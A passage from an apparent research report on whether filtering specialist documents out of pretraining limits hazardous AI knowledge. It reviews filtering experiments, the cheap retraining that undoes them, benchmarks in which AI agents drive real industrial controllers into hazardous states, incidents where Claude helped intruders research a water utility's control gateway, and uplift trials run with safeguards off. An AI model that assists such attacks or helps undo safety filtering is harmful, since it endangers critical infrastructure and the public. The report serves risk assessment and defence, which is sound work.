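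Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When a small model gets better at predicting a nuclear physics paper, most of the improvement comes from learning English and scientific style, which it can pick up from other text. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its improvement comes from learning the physics, which a model trained on filtered data can't do. Sample sentences support this account, because nearly all the extra loss after filtering fell on specialist terms such as "fission".

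The effects in this study were much smaller than those in medicine. Roland and colleagues report the inverse of the slowdown, so a value of 1 means removal had no effect. At 200 million parameters, two other removal methods, whose results closely tracked those of filtering, gave values between 0.6 and 0.7, or a slowdown of about 1.5 times. One likely reason is that the four subjects together made up only 1% of the training text, so even the unfiltered model had little chance to learn them. Medical text made up far more of Rathi and Radford's corpus. Niche engineering text is probably closer to the 1% case, and removing it might have little measurable effect on a small model but a larger effect on a large one.

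Both research groups tested only models far smaller than current commercial ones, so neither set of experiments rules out a reversal of the trend. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool supplies with the question.

### Protein models

A study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several partners extends the question to data other than ordinary language. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

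Filtering harmed letter prediction on viral proteins more with each increase in model size, while performance on other proteins stayed almost the same. In another test, the models predicted how small changes would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it, while scores on other proteins rose by 0.232 and 0.231. The filtered models therefore got only about a third of the benefit of greater size on viral proteins, but almost all of it on other proteins. The estimate of a third is rough, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%, and the team trained each model only once.

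These averages combine uneven effects across virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 78% of the damage to letter prediction, and the unfiltered model had also done best on that family. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, so removing documents on a subject the model would have learned little about may change very little.

Broader filters gave diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing about 42 times as many sequences did only 1.6 times as much damage. Narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed, and the models did not readily generalize from one family to another.

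However, further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. Recovering letter prediction cost between $47 and $79 in computing time for the largest model, and would have cost roughly $15 at the same prices for the model with 650 million parameters. Even the largest model needed at most 1.4 billion tokens to recover, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used to pretrain each model.

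AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The data company Scale and its research partners report that Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers left dangerous pathogens out of its training data, may still contain harmful knowledge, and that common techniques can recover it. Maiwald and colleagues also trained unfiltered versions of their models, so their study shows more clearly how much filtering removed and how much came back.

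### How a strong filter can be cheap to undo

The slowdown shows how poorly the rest of the corpus substitutes for the missing text, while the amount of training needed for recovery depends on how quickly the model learns from that text.

A model trained on a trillion tokens without a single pump manual might predict pump manuals no better than an unfiltered model with a thousandth of its training, because novels and news stories teach almost nothing about shaft seals. Someone who wanted to fix this would train the model on the manuals, which might come to a few million tokens, rather than on more novels. The model has already learned English, arithmetic and some physics, so it would only have to learn what is specific to pumps. We therefore can't tell from the 1,000-fold slowdown whether this extra training would cost ten dollars or ten thousand.

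Filtering causes a larger loss in bigger models, relative to their unfiltered counterparts, but bigger models also learn faster from each example. In the protein study the larger loss mattered more, so bigger models needed more tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found that bigger medical models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. Differences in the original training help reconcile these results. The protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, whereas the medical models' training grew with their size, so a fixed amount of further training would have been a smaller share of the total for a bigger model.

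Adding suppression during pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did in DETER, makes recovery take more training. At about a billion parameters, their filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel. With suppression added, it took about 2.1 million tokens, more than 20 times as many, and general ability suffered little. Both amounts are small in absolute terms, however, and every method they tested was reversible.

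Different measures may explain why these models recovered so quickly, while the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment had not fully caught up after 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model trained on general web pages. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the style of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, an ability that may take much longer to relearn. This explanation fits the protein result less well, because those models recovered on predicting the effects of changes as well as on predicting letters.

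### From medicine and proteins to engineering text

Sentences about engineering, like those about medicine, appear throughout ordinary documents. A forum post about a flooded basement may explain how a pump works, and a court report may describe why a boiler failed. Token filtering suits such text better than document filtering, provided the filter can recognise the right tokens.

Engineering vocabulary makes that harder, but it may still be possible. Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, which helps it distinguish a computer virus from a biological one. A similar classifier could learn to distinguish a heart valve from a steam valve. Experts would not need to label every word. When Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers with labels for whole sentences or documents, the filters worked only slightly worse.

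Deciding what to label is a harder problem. Medicine and biology overlap but are different subjects, whereas dangerous and safe engineering knowledge often consists of the same facts. The pressure at which a vessel bursts, for example, matters both to the person protecting it and to someone who wants to damage it, and the surrounding text can't make it useful to only one of them. Rathi and Radford say that pretraining filters are hard to get right for dual-use information. A token filter could remove information about a chosen process or type of equipment, but this would affect all users. Developers might then release separate versions for trusted users.

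Filtering also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and adding even a few more random errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely relevant and relying on a larger model to learn the harmless material from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this can work, but it worsened performance in every area.

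Broad filtering could also waste useful data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concerns filters that remove low-quality text, not hazardous text, and finds that when data is limited, training without a filter can work best given enough compute. If even apparent junk can help a large model, discarding millions of ordinary engineering pages to catch a few hazardous ones probably weakens the model, although general tests may not show it.

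The protein study is a weaker guide to how well a filter for engineering text would work. Protein databases record each sequence's source organism, and the researchers could also search for close relatives of the sequences they wanted to remove. There is no comparable catalogue of web pages that mention a reactor's operating limits.

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of leaving such labels incomplete by labelling only half of the training text and treating the rest as harmless, as a developer with an imperfect catalogue would have to do. The filtered model still predicted the target subjects as well as an unfiltered model given 85% of the training, so most of the ability survived. With a method that steers each subject into a removable part of the network, the figure fell to 60%. For knowledge as scattered as industrial engineering, this experiment is probably a better guide than the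 7,000-fold slowdown.

Knowledge scattered across many documents may also be harder to restore after filtering. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the missing data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public and well organised. The cost would also be low for a machine with a published manual. But if a token filter had removed individual sentences from millions of forum posts, news stories and court reports, anyone restoring the knowledge would first have to find those sentences, which could cost far more than the computing.

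## Tests and incident reports from industrial domains

Most tests of industrial competence score one finished model, whereas a filtering experiment compares two. These tests measure S(M(C)) in the contribution formula but not the other term, the score of the same model trained without the documents. A model that answers 80% of reactor questions correctly might still have scored 80%, or only 40%, if its developer had removed every reactor manual from the training data. The tests do show how competent models are, and the mix of right and wrong answers sometimes hints at where the knowledge came from.

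### Nuclear engineering and professional certificates

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a test from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has 1,239 questions, all based on one nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 are true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 are calculations taken from the textbook's exercises, and 283 need an answer of a few words. Experts wrote some of the non-calculation questions, and a language model wrote the rest, which the researchers screened by hand. They tested nine models, six of which are listed here with their percentages of correct answers.

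| Model | True or false | Calculation | Short answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

The results show that only three of the nine models did best on the true-or-false questions, although Yuchi and colleagues write that most did. These questions are also the easiest to guess. A model that could answer 60% of them and guessed the rest would score about 80%, so GPT-5.2's 82% on short answers is better evidence of knowledge. Mistral 7B scored below chance on the true-or-false questions, probably because it didn't answer in the required format.

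An open-weight model got the best overall score, so anyone can download this level of competence. But the score is very weak evidence about what models learn from manuals. One question is what to call nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. A model could learn the answer (isotopes) from encyclopedias or school courses without training on the textbook, let alone on a plant's documentation. The calculation questions depend partly on skill at arithmetic and choosing formulas. The open-weight model beat GPT-5.2 by nearly 13 points on those questions but trailed it slightly on the other two kinds, which suggests that it was better at calculating and had not simply trained on more text about reactors.

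Professional certificate exams are more informative about sources, because some of their questions are general and others concern a single product or standard. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, April 2026) tested models on 437 security questions from four kinds of certificate. It used 80%, a typical pass mark, to represent a competent professional.

- **General networking (200 questions).** The best models reached or passed 80%.
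- **Concepts of industrial security (43 questions).** Many of the best models passed.
- **ISA/IEC 62443, a formal standard for securing industrial systems (53 questions).** Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%.
- **The products of one security company, Fortinet (141 questions).** The best score was 62.4%.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the test on the formal standard, and that result is fragile. With 53 questions, one more wrong answer would have put it below 80%, and a later model in the same family, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored lower. The overall drop in accuracy from general to specific questions is more convincing. At least two of three very small models (3 to 4 billion parameters) correctly answered 29 of the 43 conceptual questions about industrial security. On the hardest third of the questions about the standard, even the largest models stayed below 40%, and accuracy hardly rose with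 size.

Keppler and colleagues think this slope "likely" reflects the models' training data, since web text contains plenty of general security advice but relatively little proprietary documentation and few formal standards. That would fit the results from Nvidia and Hitachi, whose models lacked specific facts about private or obscure products until trained on those facts. The flat line for the hardest questions also fits, because a bigger model cannot recall text that wasn't in its training data.

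It is still an inference, because the researchers did not look inside any model's training corpus. They took the questions from public exam-preparation sites, where people tend to share the ones they found difficult or surprising, so the product questions may simply be harder. Some of these pages may also have been in the training data, which would raise the scores for reasons unrelated to manuals. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may have closed part of the gap.

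### Chemistry in a model built for code

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that Meta built to write and reason about code. Meta tested it and three larger open-weight models on WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The cybersecurity scores come from a subset of the questions.

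| Model | Main purpose | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | Code | 64.6 | 78.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Code | 65.9 | 83.2 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 73.3 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General | 76.5 | 86.4 | 70.5 |

After the usual correction for guessing, a score of 64.6% corresponds to knowing about 53% of the chemistry answers. Source code teaches very little chemistry, so the model's training data must also have included a fair amount of scientific text. The result suggests that a model can learn many of the component facts from the general text that any capable model needs, even if its developer didn't set out to build a chemistry model or collect specialist chemistry documents.

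We don't know how specialised that text was, since textbooks, encyclopedias, research papers and safety sheets could all have supplied the same facts. Some of the score may reflect reasoning rather than knowledge, because a model that reasons before answering can rule out implausible choices. The questions also have little to do with running a chemical plant.

There is weak evidence that the mix of text matters. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as Code World Model, yet the two code models scored about the same on chemistry, 7 to 12 points below the general models. If size were the main influence, Qwen3-Coder should have scored higher than Code World Model. But these four models come from three companies and differ in much more than their data, and each chemistry score has a margin of error of more than four points.

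Meta also tested models on biology questions that usually require one particular research paper. The models scored much higher when they could search a collection that included those papers. A model can evidently do quite well in a field without searching and still need to look up facts that only one document contains. This is probably true of the facts in most niche manuals.

### Practical tests on simulated and real controllers

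*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models as agents on 81 tasks about electrical substations, which is closer to operating equipment than answering exam questions is. An agent chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it finishes or runs out of time. The agents had to interpret configuration files in 30 tasks, analyse recordings of network traffic in another 30, and interact with a simulated substation device in the remaining 21.

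The researchers ran the tasks with and without software tools that handle the substation's communication protocols. Overall, success rose from 58.1% without the tools to 77.8% with them. In the breakdown by model, most of the improvement comes from the live tasks.

| Model | Live tasks, without → with tools | All tasks, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1 → 98.1 | 82.5 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5 → 82.4 | 69.8 → 89.4 |
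| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2 → 82.6 | 67.9 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3 → 76.6 | 69.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9 → 57.2 | 36.3 → 56.5 |

(Averaging the last column gives 65% and 83%, higher than the headline figures but with a similar gain.)

The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so the tools supplied something the models could not reliably provide themselves. This might have been knowledge of the protocols, or the ability to write working communication software quickly and without small errors. Either way, someone had already turned the relevant documentation into a program, and a model that can call the program doesn't need to remember the documentation. Test scores obtained with such tools therefore reveal even less about what the model learned in pretraining.

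Keppler and colleagues conclude that the models have "internalized" knowledge of the substation standards, because the models could interpret the configuration files. GPT-5.1 got about 95% of those tasks right with or without the tools. The models probably know some of the terminology, but the files are structured text with labelled parts, and some prompts explained abbreviations from the standards. A model could get many of these tasks right by reading carefully, with little prior knowledge. The study can't distinguish prior knowledge from careful reading. It also used simulated devices running open software instead of manufacturers' own equipment.

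*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) connected four real commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), each from a different manufacturer, to four simulated processes involving tanks and heating. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as pumps and heaters. Each agent already had network access to a controller and had to bring the simulated process into a hazardous state and keep it there for 30 seconds. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs.

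Agents succeeded in 75 of the 240 runs, or 31.3%. GPT 5.5 accounted for just over half of these successes, with 38 in its 48 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 runs, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Only GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, and it succeeded on all three attempts with 9 of them.

The agents received a description of the process and the goal, but not the controller's program or a guide to its memory. They could not search for a manual because the test network had no internet connection, but they had public software libraries for communicating with industrial equipment. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable agent can work out much of the missing knowledge about a target during the task, so obscure equipment and scarce documentation slow an attack but do not reliably prevent it. The results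 support this conclusion for GPT 5.5 in this laboratory.

However, the agents may have relied heavily on general knowledge of industrial equipment, which is different from knowledge of one installation. Of the 240 runs, 98 ended before the agent had obtained any valid data from the controller. Nearly all of these involved the same two controllers, from which only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever obtained valid data. The controllers differed in several ways at once, and Zhou and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause. Public documentation may be scarcer for these two controllers, and the two successful models may have learned more of it. But GPT 5.5 was also much better than most of the other models at the later stages, so it may just be a stronger agent.

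Another 62 runs failed later, after the agent had changed a value that the process used. Two further comparisons show how much the surroundings mattered:

- With a software controller that used one common protocol, all 60 runs got as far as changing such a value, compared with 57% of runs on the physical controllers. Among the runs that got this far, final success was about the same (50.0% and 54.7%).
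- When agents could see more about the state of the process, success after such a change rose from 44.2% to 64.0%.

Memorisation can't easily explain the second result, because the weights and the equipment stayed the same. The agents did better because they had more information at the time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* similarly found that performance kept rising as models were given more computation for a task, with no sign of levelling off. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on an attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Extra computation during a task adds no documents to the weights, although it may help a model make better use of the ones it trained on.

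### Planning attacks on power and water systems

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of whether models can plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

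Frenos showed that some models can assemble a plan that meets its criteria when they already have information about the target. Nobody carried out the plans. The warning that freely available models will soon make such attacks easier is a forecast, though a plausible one given how quickly open-weight models have improved. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells security testing for industrial systems.

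The tests don't show that memorised documentation accounted for the models' scores. Because the models received information about the targets, much of the task was to combine those facts. The wide spread in scores could come from differences in reasoning, background knowledge or willingness to comply. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't compare the scores with what is known about each model's training. According to Sabin, one of the company's founders said the set-up was fairly simple and that a more capable one could have improved the results.

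### What investigators found in real attacks

Engineering knowledge can matter a great deal in a real attack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary computer crime. A few reached machinery, and the attackers' understanding of the equipment set the damaging ones apart. At an Israeli food producer, for example, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. This judgement was made after the fact, when an attacker who caused damage will tend to look knowledgeable. The review gives a reason to care where such knowledge comes from, but it does not trace the attackers' knowledge to an AI model.

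The nearest thing to direct evidence is an attack on a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates to January 2026. The intruder used Claude extensively. The industrial security firm Dragos investigated, and its report *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude recognised a gateway to the utility's industrial systems without being given any context about such systems, then researched the vendor's documentation extensively. Attempts to get through the gateway failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the industrial systems.

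The investigators established that Claude identified the gateway and looked up documents about it, but how it first recognized the gateway is a matter of inference. Claude may have learned about the product in pretraining or worked out the gateway's purpose from what it could see on the utility's network. It relied at least partly on retrieval for the details. Removing the vendor's documents from pretraining might therefore have delayed Claude in recognizing the gateway, but not in researching it.

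In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign against a widely used family of industrial controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), reports that unidentified attackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet and using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers drew on public information about the controllers and on open-source software libraries. The agencies assess that the activity was "likely" reconnaissance in preparation for disrupting critical infrastructure. The advisory lists disruption, accidents and equipment damage as possible consequences but does not report that any occurred.

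The advisory also states that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools. The agencies give no measurements to support this and do not explain how they identified the scripts as AI-generated. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, quotes an outside expert, Frenos chief executive Brian Proctor, who agrees that AI has shortened the process of turning a published flaw into a working script. Many security specialists would probably find the claim reasonable, but it depends on what these attackers could have done without AI, which nobody observed.

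Nothing in the advisory shows that memorised industrial documentation mattered. The open-source libraries already contained the knowledge needed to communicate with the controllers, so a model mainly had to write code around them. The attackers could also have pasted public information into their prompts. Exposed equipment has the clearest role, since the agencies mainly advised taking controllers off the internet, updating them and strengthening access controls. TechCentral.ie reports that Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and pointed to possible misconfigurations.

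Attacks on American water utilities a few weeks earlier show how much disruption exposure alone can allow. According to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency announced on 30 July 2026 that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July and that some of the activity had "degraded water operations". The effects included flooding and loss of pressure. News organisations later put the number of states at 12 or more. Greig describes the alleged involvement of Iranian actors, but the FBI announcement did not attribute the activity to anyone.

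The security company Forescout counted 4,407 internet-facing Rockwell controllers, 2,844 of them in the United States. The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) reports that 22 were in cities affected by the water attacks, though Forescout could not confirm that attackers had compromised any of them. Forescout believes the publicly described effects did not require exploiting a software flaw, because the controllers were already reachable. If so, an attacker would have needed fairly little engineering knowledge, whether or not AI was involved.

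Forescout also ran a laboratory test in which Claude helped adapt an existing attack on one controller to a different controller model. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the adaptation worked, took eight hours and cost $536, but that it required a lot of help from the researchers and a later AI-generated program accidentally destroyed the device. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes sessions in which Claude had access to reference files, analysis tools and the controller itself. The test showed that a model can speed up this kind of work for experts. It is not evidence that Claude remembered the controller's documentation, because Claude had so much material to consult.

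Better incident reports would only partly solve this problem. An investigator with the attacker's chat logs can see that a model opened a manual, as in Mexico, but can't tell from them which of the billions of documents in the corpus helped the model understand it. Finding out whether particular documents helped would require a comparison with a second model trained without them.

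## Trials of whether AI helps people with hazardous technical work

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Chat logs can't measure this because they show what the attacker asked the model, not what the attacker would have managed alone. Researchers published several uplift trials in 2025 and 2026, mostly in biology.

### How an uplift trial works

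Researchers recruit people like those whose abilities they want to study, such as students who have never worked in a laboratory. They randomly assign each participant to a group that can use the model or a group that can't. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in talent, education and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Careful researchers also register their definition of success in advance and use graders who don't know which group produced the work.

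For a task that people either complete or fail,

uplift = success rate with the model and the internet − success rate with the internet alone.

Both groups need internet access because much of the information a model provides comes from public documents. Suppose 10% of apprentices can repair a certain pump with no help, 50% can with the internet, and 60% can with the internet and a model. Comparing the last group with the first would suggest that the model adds 50 percentage points, when it adds only 10 and the other 40 come from manuals and videos that anyone can find.

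Even an internet-only group may be the wrong comparison. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023. That baseline shows how much AI has changed what people can do since then, but not how much a new model adds for someone who can already download a strong open-weight one.

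### Active Site's laboratory trial

Early trials mostly asked people to plan or to find information. RAND and OpenAI each published one in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect. The few laboratory studies, including the Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift*, had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a research group, then ran a far larger one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices, most of them undergraduates.

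From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks, which used a type of virus that does not cause disease, together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials to request.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for this group, whose members could read forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging. All participants had received four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to groups. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group admitted occasionally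 using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the researchers estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

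Models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The significance tests were for improvement only, which makes significance easier to reach, and leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

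Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful.

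A model can help with most steps of a job and barely change how many people finish it. Suppose a job has five steps, and a novice has a 70% chance of getting through each of the first four and a 10% chance of getting through the last. About 2.4% of novices will finish. If a model raises each of the first four chances to 90% but doesn't help with the last step, about 6.6% will finish. In groups of 77, roughly two people would finish without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

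Experts had expected a clearer result. In a companion survey, biology specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

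The trial's other limitation is its age. Current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the estimate of 1.42 may already be too low. A co-author, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what quicker written tests seem to show.

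### Trials at a computer

The effect was much larger when novices worked on biology questions at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio with 57 participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

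The paper's headline is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the odds ratio is roughly

(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9,

and rounding probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. In ordinary terms, accuracy rose about three and a half times. This is a large effect, but novices with models still got most answers wrong.

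The table gives average scores, as percentages, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A biology programming task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| A long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. All the written answers came from the same ten people, some participants had experience testing models, and the researchers could not rule out AI use outside their platform.

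The long virology task is the most relevant to the effect of documents. The researchers gave every participant the published paper behind the task, and the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from finding literature to reading it. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from models finding or recalling information that the internet group failed to find. That would match the filtering experiment, in which models trained without biology documents did nearly as well as unfiltered ones once they had the relevant abstract. But the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, either of which could have hidden a real benefit.

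RAND's AISI-commissioned trial of computer attacks found little clear uplift, even though participants did all the work at a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a sequence of challenges.

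Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices' gains were largest on the first few questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Active Site's novices also started more tasks when they had models.

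Most of the written questions in Scale AI's computer-based trial stood alone, so a model that knew one answer could raise the score, whereas participants in RAND's computer-based trial had to complete a whole sequence of steps. Refusals also hindered RAND's participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. Active Site had turned off the safety classifiers, so its trial comes closer to measuring what the models could do, while RAND's also reflects how well the models' safeguards worked.

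### Developers' own trials

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. It apparently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study, which used a much older model. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues write that such trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

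Anthropic ran a larger trial for Claude Mythos Preview. People with doctorates in biology, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
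| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Anthropic reports that the group using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six people with only the internet, but no protocol was complete and the best had two critical failures. Participants appear to have done worse with the newer Opus model than with the older one. That may be chance, or it may be because participants in the older trial had an extra day to fit in their 16 hours. Differences of about one failure between groups this small are weak evidence about the models.

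The model did about as well without a human participant, averaging 4.0 critical failures over five runs. On this task, people with doctorates seem to have added little to what the model could write by itself.

The trial closest to industrial engineering was in chemistry and is described in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet, all on plans for a new chemical threat. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet group but gives no effect size. With groups this small, one unusually good or bad chemist in the internet group could change the conclusion. Even if the model made no difference, all seven chemists who used it would outscore the other three in one of every 120 trials on average.

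Participants and expert reviewers also reported that the model made arithmetic errors and gave different estimates when asked again. Its wording was equally confident whether a number was found in a source, interpolated or made up, and users could tell which only by working the number out again. A model trained without a machine's manual might invent an operating limit in the same way, and a novice would have no reason to doubt it.

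Two other exercises in these system cards gave every team the model, so they do not measure uplift over the internet. For Mythos 5, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three with a plant disease specialist, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. In a repeat for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Graders of the first exercise estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this.

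None of the trials described here involved nuclear engineering or industrial control. The RAND trial covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. These overlap only partly with industrial control, since a person who can break into an office network may still not know what a plant's controllers do.

### Tacit knowledge and wrong advice

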